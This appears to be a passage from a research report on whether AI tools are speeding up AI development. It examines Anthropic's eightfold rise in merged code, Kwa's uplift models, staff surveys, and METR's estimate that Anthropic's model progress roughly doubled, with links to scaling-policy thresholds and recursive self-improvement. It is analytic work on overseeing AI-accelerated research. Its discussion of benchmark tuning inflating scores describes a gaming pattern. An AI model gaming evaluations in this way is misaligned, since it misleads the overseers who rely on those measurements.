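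**Delay** must explain part of the gap, because releases rose gradually after adoption while commits jumped at once. The estimates stop at 30 weeks, and the app figures cover only three months of use. A fixed delay can also look like a permanent gap while activity is still growing. If releases follow code by six months and code output doubles every six months, releases will stay at half the level of code, even if every line eventually ships.

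Activity was still growing. Agents started more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). The existing studies therefore provide little evidence about the period when agents were most active. Claude Code's early users also made sharply more commits when a better model, Opus 4.5, arrived in November 2025, only months before the data end. To test for delay, researchers would need to follow the same developers for another year or two and see whether their releases catch up.

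**Better software, or more internal software,** would not show up in most of these measures. A release that fixes 30 bugs counts the same as one that fixes three, and the GitHub study covers no private projects. That exclusion could matter a lot, because about three quarters of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent in November 2025 used it only in private projects, according to Microsoft's data.

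Chen and Stratton's evidence weighs against a large hidden gain, because a company's issue tracker normally includes internal work and bug fixes. DORA's respondents also reported less stable delivery with more AI use, which would be surprising if quality had improved a lot. But an accountant who asks an agent for a script to sort invoices probably won't open an issue for it, publish a release or put it in an app store. Even if the script saves her an hour every week, none of these studies would record the gain.

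## Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code

Most companies in these studies use AI tools to build something else. Anthropic uses its Claude models to build the next Claude models, so a rise in its engineers' productivity could speed up AI progress itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives three figures:

- In the second quarter of 2026, engineers merged about eight times as much code per person per day as they did before 2025.
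- Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging in May 2026, up from a few percent before the release of Claude Code in February 2025.
- In a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the newest model as they would have without any AI.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because a line count measures quantity, not quality. It also thinks the fourfold estimate is somewhat too high. It doesn't give a corrected number for either, but outside researchers have tried to estimate one.

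### What Anthropic counted

For each period, Anthropic divides the lines of code merged by the number of active contributors. An active contributor is anyone who has written merged code in the past twelve months, so a salesperson who merged one small script in that time counts as much as an engineer who merges code every day.

The average can therefore change even if regular contributors' output stays the same. Suppose 80 regular contributors merge 100 lines a day each and 20 occasional ones merge 5. The average is 81 lines. If the occasional contributors stop coding, the average eventually rises to 100, a gain of 23%. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who analysed the figures in July 2026, doubts that this has happened on a large scale. AI may well have lowered the average by letting more non-programmers write a little code.

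Anthropic describes the eightfold rise as the experience of the "typical engineer", but Kwa points out that it is a ratio of averages. If ten engineers each merge 100 lines a day, and later nine of them merge 200 and the tenth merges 6,200, the average rises eightfold but the typical engineer's output only doubles. The article also gives two different baselines, 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so it makes little difference which of those years the company used. A baseline that included 2025, when output was already climbing, would make the rise more impressive.

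The 80% figure is the share of lines merged into production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The remaining fifth of an eightfold output is 1.6 times everything that engineers used to merge, but they probably don't write 60% more code by hand than before. Anthropic says that its tracing misses some of Claude's code and that the remainder includes files that other programs generate automatically. Its leaders put Claude's share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

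Counting pull requests gives a much smaller rise. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, an earlier product announcement, reports 67% more merged pull requests per engineer per day as use of Claude Code spread. Kwa reads the company's chart as showing that lines of code per person were 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025. If the two figures cover roughly the same period, the average pull request grew by about half. The announcement describes pull requests as a close proxy for what engineering teams care about, though it also advertised a dashboard that counts them.

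Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, which makes deliberate padding less likely. Many staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. But another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and a successful session may have done work that wasn't needed.

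Code volume has also risen sharply outside AI laboratories. According to Anthropic, GitHub recorded about a billion commits in 2025 and was on pace for roughly 14 billion in 2026. More code is therefore weak evidence of faster AI research without some way to connect the two.

### From lines of code to research

To estimate researcher uplift, Kwa makes that connection with a production function, a formula economists use to relate a process's inputs to its outputs. An uplift of two means that AI is as useful as making every researcher twice as fast at everything.

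The simplest version is called Cobb-Douglas. It has two inputs, code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, reading results and talking to colleagues:

research output = code^b × other work^(1 − b)

Here b is the share of research time that went into coding before AI. Kwa uses a half, roughly the median of what people suggested when asked. Suppose code output rises eightfold and AI doesn't help with the other work at all. Then the second term stays the same, and:

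uplift = 8^0.5 = √8 ≈ 2.83

Each doubling of code raises research output by a factor of about 1.41. Eight times as much code is three doublings, so it raises research output by a factor of about 2.8 (1.41 × 1.41 × 1.41).

The uplift depends heavily on the share of research time spent coding. If that share were a third, the uplift would be the cube root of eight, which is 2. At two thirds it would be 4. Houck and colleagues' upper figure for an average developer, 30%, would mean an uplift of 1.9. Research engineers at an AI laboratory may well code more than that. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how its staff spent their time before 2025. Kwa is quite uncertain about the share and says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

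AI might help with the other work too. If it made that work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

### Can more code make up for less of everything else?

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution for software releases. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, this elasticity is always one. Kwa also tries a more general formula, CES (constant elasticity of substitution), in which it can take other values.

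Let σ be the elasticity and g the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. With half of research time spent coding, and with researchers who divide their time in the most productive way, the formula gives:

uplift = (0.5 × g^(σ − 1) + 0.5)^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

code output = g^σ ÷ uplift^(σ − 1)

Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, but the company has published the code output. Kwa therefore picks a value for σ, finds the g that makes code output equal 8, and calculates the uplift. With σ = 2, for example, the first formula becomes (g + 1) ÷ 2. A g of 4.83 gives an uplift of 2.91 and a code output of 4.83² ÷ 2.91, which is 8.

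| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding now | Researcher uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The elasticity changes almost everything in the table except the last column, because two effects roughly cancel. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers have little use for more of it and move their time elsewhere. To produce eight times as much code, they would then need AI to make coding enormously faster, which would also free a lot of time for the rest of the job. When code is a good substitute, they spend nearly the whole week coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the same output.

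They cancel this neatly only by coincidence. When the elasticity σ is near one, the sensitivity of the uplift to σ is proportional to L × (L ÷ 2 − 1), where L is the natural logarithm of the rise in code output. This is zero when L is 2, which corresponds to a rise of about 7.4 times, close to Anthropic's eightfold rise (L = 2.08). If Anthropic's engineers merged fifty times as much code as before, elasticities between 0.5 and 2 would give uplifts from 3.7 to 13.5, so the method becomes less useful if code output keeps rising.

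Kwa also uses the eightfold rise to rule out the possibility that code and other work are perfect complements, like cars and wheels. If they were, σ would be zero and the uplift formula would become Amdahl's law, the bottleneck formula from the previous section. A researcher who spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding could then only double her other work, even if coding took no time. She could use only twice as much code, whereas Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much.

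That argument depends on people merging code only when it is useful. If more than three quarters of Anthropic's new lines contributed nothing to research, useful output would have less than doubled, and perfect complements would fit the data again.

Kwa considers elasticities below 0.5 implausible, because they would mean that AI made coding more than 23 times as fast and that it now takes up less than 17% of researchers' time. Yet Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25 for software on GitHub. With that value, Kwa's formulas imply that coding became about 270 times as fast and that researchers now spend 1.5% of their time on it. The two elasticities don't describe quite the same thing, since Demirer's concerns the steps from code to a release and Kwa's concerns code and the rest of research. But the conflict would also disappear if many of Anthropic's new lines were worth little, which is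 some reason to take that possibility seriously.

### Routine code and important code

So far, the model treats every line alike. AI probably speeds up work on a quick plotting script more than work on the code that controls a training run, where a mistake could waste weeks of computing time. Kwa therefore splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts that can't easily replace each other, and assumes that the speed-up for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code. If AI let engineers write low-stakes code eight times as fast, they would write high-stakes code only twice as fast.

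If researchers used to split their coding time equally between routine and important code, AI would have to speed up routine code about 23 times and important code 2.8 times to produce eight times as many lines. Most of the additional lines would be routine, so the total value of the code would rise by a factor of about 6.2 instead of eight. The uplift is the square root of 6.2, or 2.49. Across the splits that Kwa finds plausible, from 30% to 90% routine code, it ranges from 2.33 to 2.66. These figures assume that the speedup for important code is the cube root of the speedup for routine code, which is itself a guess, and a wider gap between the two speedups would lower them further.

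### What would bring the estimate below two

AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers with tasks in both conditions added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per pull request when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central estimate. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 leaves a rise of about 4.4 times, for which the model with two kinds of code gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

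Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Lines of code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise, so a switch from human code to wordier AI code can't explain most of it. This argument is good as long as newer models aren't much wordier than older ones, and Kwa has only anecdotes about that. People who no longer have time to read their code may also let it become bloated.

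Some of the new code is barely useful and does things nobody would have bothered to do before. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming how all the tasks in a project depend on each other and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. The METR researcher had the same problem with her dashboard.

Such code must have some value if people choose their tasks sensibly. Suppose AI turns a 25-hour job into a one-hour job. A researcher who spends an hour on it must expect at least as much benefit as from an hour of writing core code by hand, so the result is worth at least 4% as much as 25 hours of that work. That minimum is very low, and if much of Anthropic's new code were close to it, the line count would be nearly meaningless.

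Some of the extra work that Claude makes easy is substantial, though. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic would not have assigned anyone to it for that long, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of the work an engineer would otherwise have done, but customers presumably noticed the drop in errors.

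The model assumes that people divide their time to get the most research done. But they may spend more time coding because AI has made it more fun, or because it is easier than the difficult thinking that a project needs. METR's first trial gives reason to doubt the assumption, because developers kept using AI tools that were slowing them down.

Anthropic also sells software, including Claude Code, and the line count doesn't separate product code from research code. A new feature for paying customers can be valuable without helping to develop the next model. Suppose half of Anthropic's contributors work on products and merge 13 times as much code as before, while the other half do research and merge three times as much. If both groups started from the same level, the overall increase is still eightfold, but the simple model gives the researchers an uplift of only 1.7. Kwa accepts that a gain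 concentrated outside research would mean less research acceleration, but doesn't adjust for it.

In a comment that Kwa published with the analysis, Kwa's colleague Nate Rush objected to an earlier draft. Rush finds a twofold uplift for a single researcher plausible, but thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much real code. Rush is also more worried than Kwa about which people the average covers, and believes that at this early stage "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully".

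The next table applies these corrections to the simple square-root model and also varies the share of time that researchers used to spend coding.

| Assumption about the new code | Rise in useful code | Uplift if coding was a third of the job | Half | Two thirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every line counts | 8 times | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 times | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
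| 1.5 times as wordy, and half of it worthless | 2.7 times | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Kwa concludes that uplift from coding agents is probably above two, with 2.5 as a central estimate. The table seems to justify less confidence, because reasonable assumptions give values between 1.4 and 4. The elasticity gets most of the mathematics but matters much less to the result than the time share and the quality of the code. Anthropic could narrow the range with little effort by asking a model to shorten samples of old and new code without changing what they do, then comparing how much disappears from each.

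### Asking the staff

The fourfold survey estimate is at the top of that range. Anthropic first published it in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. According to the card, staff gave widely varying answers, with a geometric mean of about four. Anthropic said it took this result seriously because it matched the company's own experience of the model. The card doesn't include the survey question.

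Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is a response from an AI safety organisation that found the claim both alarming and hard to interpret. It lists four things that people might mean by productivity uplift:

- how much faster everyone would have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are now
- how many times as many similar people the company would need, without AI
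- how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI
- what share of the work AI does

Different measures of productivity gains can give very different numbers for the same situation. Having four times as many people is less useful than having the same people work four times as fast, because some steps have to wait for others. An AI that does 90% of the work doesn't make a company ten times as productive, because people still spend time working out what to ask for and checking the results.

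Redwood Research's own guess for the first quantity was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. It believed that well-informed employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If it became convinced the true figure was 4, it would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four. The vagueness bothered it because few other measurements could change a forecast that much. It asked Anthropic to publish the question and say how long people had spent answering, and suggested that an outside organisation run such surveys.

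Anthropic has since supplied some of this in its June article, where it explains that staff compared their output with and without AI on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude most of the dashboards, so the answers are probably closer to measuring how much faster people do old tasks than how much more they produce overall. However, the company acknowledges that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and cites METR's finding that developers overestimate their gains.

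Staff can also overestimate a new model at first. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some staff claimed that it had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Redwood Research's 1.55 is no better documented than the 4. It is an informed guess that Redwood Research describes as low-confidence and low-precision. Redwood Research would rather survey employees who are interested in AI forecasting and understand the definitions than survey a random sample. Such employees would be less likely to misunderstand the question, but they may have read the same forecasts as Redwood Research and share its views.

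METR had already criticised another of Anthropic's staff surveys, in which 16 people assessed an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. This one asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic relied on the answers as its main evidence that the model couldn't automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults:

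- The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box.
- The survey introduced itself as a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a risk threshold, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged staff towards low answers.
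- Five people gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them to check what they meant, but not the people whose answers implied a low risk.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, yet the company reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

The selective follow-up is the most instructive of these. If people misread a question in both directions, correcting only the answers a company finds worrying will make the result look more reassuring than the staff's real views. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. It recommended letting people answer with any percentage from 0 to 100, using neutral wording and surveying more people.

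METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. It based that on its own tests and on the months in which the public had used the model without any credible report of it automating a field of research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way. (Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review under the two organisations' agreement, but it requested no redactions.)

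For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people a similar question. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four saw a 50% chance of this within three months. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would lower the numbers, as it had the last time, but this time it did not revise the answers. About the same proportion of staff had first given worrying answers about Opus 4.6, by most accounts a much weaker model. A survey with so few people and such coarse answers could easily miss a large change in what the models can do.

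### From faster researchers to faster research

Even if Kwa's 2.83 is correct, AI progress would not be 2.83 times as fast, because researchers also need computer chips to test their ideas. A researcher who can prepare three experiments in the time one used to take may still have to wait for the same chips.

Redwood Research proposes another Cobb-Douglas formula for this:

pace of research = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

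If effective labour and computing power both double, the pace doubles. If AI raises effective labour by a factor of 2.83 and computing power stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. Kwa uses this calculation to convert researcher uplift into research acceleration. Doubling the pace without more computing power would require an uplift of about 3.5.

Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better methods and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly enlarge. An uplift of four would make research on methods a little more than twice as fast, but overall AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. The same calculation reduces Kwa's 1.77 to about 1.5, and doubling overall progress would require an uplift of 5.3.

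The exponents are rough judgements. Redwood Research also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, and the choice of exponent matters about as much as the dispute over uplift. The table leaves out the extra step for training runs.

| Researcher uplift | Pace if labour's exponent is 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.55 (Redwood Research's guess) | 1.14 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| 2 (Kwa's model, corrected for wordiness) | 1.23 | 1.46 | 1.62 |
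| 2.83 (Kwa's simple model) | 1.37 | 1.77 | 2.07 |
| 4 (Anthropic's survey) | 1.52 | 2.14 | 2.64 |

Anthropic seems to give labour even less weight. Its system card states that a fourfold uplift yields less than a doubling of overall progress, and that a doubling would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40-fold. If so, the exponent in a formula of this kind would be about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift would speed up progress by only 30%. Redwood Research is very sceptical of this. It notes that in another public model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, a doubling requires only about an eightfold uplift. It wants Anthropic to publish its reasoning or let an outside reviewer see it. That is a fair request, because the company uses a doubling of progress as a threshold in its safety policy.

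That policy counts only the acceleration that AI causes, because Anthropic wants to detect a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development, and a company can also move faster by hiring people or buying chips. Kwa points out that this omits the effect of growth in computing power, which is tripling every year. By the same formula, that growth alone multiplies the pace of research by about 1.6 a year. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would be about five times as fast by the time the AI-caused part had doubled.

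In August 2026, Anthropic said in a new risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of its merged production code. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but didn't yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. With Redwood Research's central exponent, a speedup of less than two times corresponds to an uplift below about 3.5. Redwood Research's guess and all of Kwa's estimates are below that limit, so Anthropic's statement does little to narrow them down.

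## METR's assessment of research pace at Anthropic

Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code and its staff surveys describe the work that goes into research. In 2026, METR tried to measure the output, which at an AI company is better models. It reported on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, such as writing a program that must pass certain tests.

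The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), the computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but it provided more than METR had expected. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

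### From the work to its result

METR had already argued for looking beyond surveys. In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR objected that the company's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to automate it. A survey about whether a model can replace a researcher could easily miss such a speedup.

Measuring how fast the models improve avoids several of the guesses Kwa needed to get from lines of code to research pace. If a laboratory's researchers run ten experiments a week instead of three but learn nothing useful from the extra seven, the models improve no faster. Wordy code and unnecessary dashboards don't improve the models either, so they can't inflate this measure.

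Everything a company does to develop its models affects how fast they improve, including hiring and buying chips, so it is again hard to separate AI's contribution from other causes. METR had no comparison group of similar laboratories working without AI.

METR had a better timeline than outsiders. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR could date unreleased models by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees. Outsiders have only release dates, so they can't see models that the company keeps to itself, and they might mistake a shorter wait before release for faster research.

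### How many benchmarks become one score

The public part of METR's case rests mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It does this in much the same way as exam boards compare pupils who sat different papers. In simplified form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

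score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. A computer estimates these values by finding the ones that best fit all the scores together. In an invented example with s = 1, an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has a difficulty of 2.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Average score | Capability |
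| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 50% | 12% | 31% | 0 |
| Second | 88% | 50% | 69% | 2 |
| Third | 98% | 88% | 93% | 4 |

The average score rises by 38 points and then by 24, which makes progress appear to slow. The second gain is smaller because the third model has little left to gain on the easy benchmark. The index rises by two each time. The index can also include a fourth model that was tested only on the hard benchmark. If that model scores 98%, its capability is 6.

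*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has since moved its own index to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

To estimate acceleration, METR plots each model's index score against its date and compares the slope of the trend before and after October 2025. A commentator who redrew the graph, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, gives the later slope as about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier slope, the earlier one was about 15:

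acceleration = 29 ÷ 15 ≈ 1.9

At the old rate, Anthropic's progress over the last year would have taken nearly two years. That doesn't mean that it released twice as many models, or that each model was twice as good. News reports tended to be unclear about this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by saying that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, without mentioning that this applies only to well-specified tasks.

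### How firm is the factor of two?

METR's estimates vary a good deal with the method.

| Basis | Rate compared with the earlier one |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

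The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row is wider because it also accounts for the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index. METR found that most of the alternatives in that row fit the data about equally well, so the data don't show which one is right.

One of these assumptions is how task difficulty is spread within a benchmark. If a model solves every task below its own level, its score is the share of tasks below that level, and the formula above assumes a particular spread of difficulty. If difficulty instead follows a bell curve, then on the easy benchmark alone, the step from 50% to 88% is worth 1.18 units and the step from 88% to 98% only 0.92. Progress that looked steady under the formula now slows by about a fifth.

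On the hard benchmark, the steps from 12% to 50% and from 50% to 88% are equal under either assumption. The choice of assumption therefore matters most when models score near 100%. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already solve most tasks. Harder benchmarks would help, but they take time to build.

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. The data may understate Anthropic's earlier results, which would make its old rate look too slow and its acceleration too large. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Competitors' scores would then be a less reliable measure of what their models can do, and Anthropic's own trend would be the better one to use. The two explanations support opposite conclusions, and an outsider has little evidence for choosing between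 them.

Tuning could also distort comparisons between one company's models. If Anthropic had trained its newer models more heavily on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, their scores would rise faster than their usefulness. This would be another case of Goodhart's law, even if nobody meant to cheat. METR's estimate avoids this bias only if the amount of tuning stayed about the same before and after October 2025. dprkay suspects that the index has a different bias, because people build new benchmarks in response to what models can already do, which may push the scores towards straight lines.

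A faster rise on gradable tasks might not extend to the rest of a researcher's job either. For example, a clear experimental result may not settle which experiment to try next. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began rising faster around 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) appeared. But it thinks progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

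### A steeper line or a single jump

A single unusually good model can make a steady trend look like an acceleration. Suppose a company's index rises steadily by 15 points a year, and the company releases a model every three months. The third model is much larger than its predecessors, which adds a one-off 8 points to it and all later models.

| Months | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
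| Index without the jump | 0 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 11.25 | 15 |
| Index with the jump | 0 | 3.75 | 15.5 | 19.25 | 23 |

The best-fit straight line through the bottom row rises by 24.6 points a year, 1.6 times the true rate, although the pace of research never changed. If the company adds two more models on the old trend, at 15 and 18 months, the apparent acceleration falls to 1.4 times. Newer models are therefore the best way to tell a jump from a lasting change.

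At Anthropic, the suspected jump is Mythos, a family of models larger than the earlier Opus models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a single jump at Mythos, with no other change, could explain the public models alone, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that repeatedly improves itself.) METR also found that the unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible.

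dprkay tried combining the two explanations and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the points quite well. If internal use of Mythos took ten weeks to affect research, the later slope is 1.69 times the old one. dprkay's tentative conclusion is that the current rate is about double, as METR estimates, but that for much of 2026 it was closer to 1.5 times. The error bars are wide enough that noise could explain part of the pattern. Still, this was a deliberate attempt to find a duller explanation, and it left most of the acceleration in place.

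The earlier trend could be misleading too. If Anthropic happened to have a slow stretch before late 2025, a return to normal would look like a speed-up.

### How much of it was AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. This only requires that computing power kept growing at its old rate, because it then adds the same amount to the slopes before and after the acceleration. If Redwood Research's split applies, a third of the earlier 15 points a year came from larger training runs and two thirds from better methods.

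| Index points per year | Before October 2025 | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From larger training runs | 5 | 5 |
| From better methods | 10 | 24 |
| Total | 15 | 29 |

Better methods would then have to arrive about 2.4 times as fast as before. But methods can improve faster for reasons other than AI, such as more or better researchers, or more chips for experiments. Two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was probably the biggest factor. Another researcher favored a non-AI explanation that is redacted in the published text.

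There is some direct evidence that AI helps researchers work faster. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take up to two days, and that with AI's help they now try far more ideas. METR also heard of early "signs of life" from AI working on its own, but judged that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. For now, most of AI's contribution would therefore come through people using it as a tool.

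METR thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a lot when the pace of research first picked up in late 2025. For October 2026, it guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR reached this figure by considered judgement rather than a repeatable calculation, and calls it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on the share.

The 80% figure also applies only to the extra progress. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, the extra is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old pace.

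| Total acceleration | If AI caused 50% of the extra | 80% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 times | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 times | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 times | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Even with perfect data, AI's share of the speedup would depend on how it is defined, because the effects of different causes can multiply. Suppose hiring alone would make research 1.2 times as fast, AI alone 1.6 times, and both together 1.92 times. Removing AI would then eliminate 0.72 of the 0.92 gain, or 78%, while adding AI to the old workforce would have produced 0.6 of it, or 65%. Both are reasonable measures of AI's contribution.

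*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) infers researcher uplift from the doubled pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She assumes that better methods now arrive two to three times as fast and that labour and experimental computing power matter about equally. Under these assumptions, uplift is the square of the speedup, or four to nine times. She raises the estimate to roughly ten times because good ideas also get harder to find. Informal emoji polls of staff on Anthropic's Slack gave an average of about 12 times for the best internal model.

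The two numbers agree closely, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and both numbers could easily be too high. Under the same assumptions, Kwa's central estimate of 2.5, based on code merged that spring, implies that methods would improve only 1.6 times as fast and overall progress would be about 1.4 times as fast. Either uplift rose steeply over the summer, other causes contributed more, or one of the models is wrong. Better internal AI models make a steep rise plausible, but it is probably not the whole explanation.

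### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence and describe that evidence in general terms.

| Subject | What the public can see |
| --- | --- |
| Index scores, including some for unreleased models | A graph that others can redraw and fit with different lines |
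| Interviews | Selected quotations, some with words removed |
| Progress in methods | METR's conclusion, without its estimates |
| Bottlenecks and forecasts | A general conclusion, without the details |
| AI's share of the acceleration | METR's guess, without its main reasons |

Readers can therefore test the claim that index scores rose faster, as dprkay did, but they have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) relays METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which readers also have to take largely on trust. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

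The hidden evidence might not settle the matter. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were quite unsure how to combine it. The METR team also did not agree unanimously on the factor of two.

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and received no compensation from Anthropic apart from free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between improving capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about that split.

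Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that the redactions made the conclusions harder to check, but defended the redactions as protecting commercially sensitive information. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. That gave it a reason to protect its methods, and perhaps also a reason to want to be seen as moving quickly.

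Outsiders can test public models themselves. METR's researchers did so in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) and found that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and that the improvement was becoming harder to measure. But such tests can't show how good the unreleased models are, or why they improved.

### Less than two, or roughly two?

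The number two matters because Anthropic's scaling policy, which sets out when the company must take extra precautions, has a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated version among the policy changes. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
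- This is plausibly due to AI automating research, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

METR's ratio of 1.9 can't be applied directly to the first condition because the baselines differ. METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period included a slow stretch, the fastest sustained rate was higher than the average, and the true ratio is below 1.9. If AI was already helping in 2025, the rate without it was lower than the average, and the true ratio is above 1.9.

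The second condition can also be read in two ways. If it requires AI alone to have doubled the pace, METR's central figures fall short, at about 1.7 times. The other reading requires only that AI plausibly drove a doubling, so the whole acceleration counts, not just AI's share. Cotra reads the policy the second way and thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

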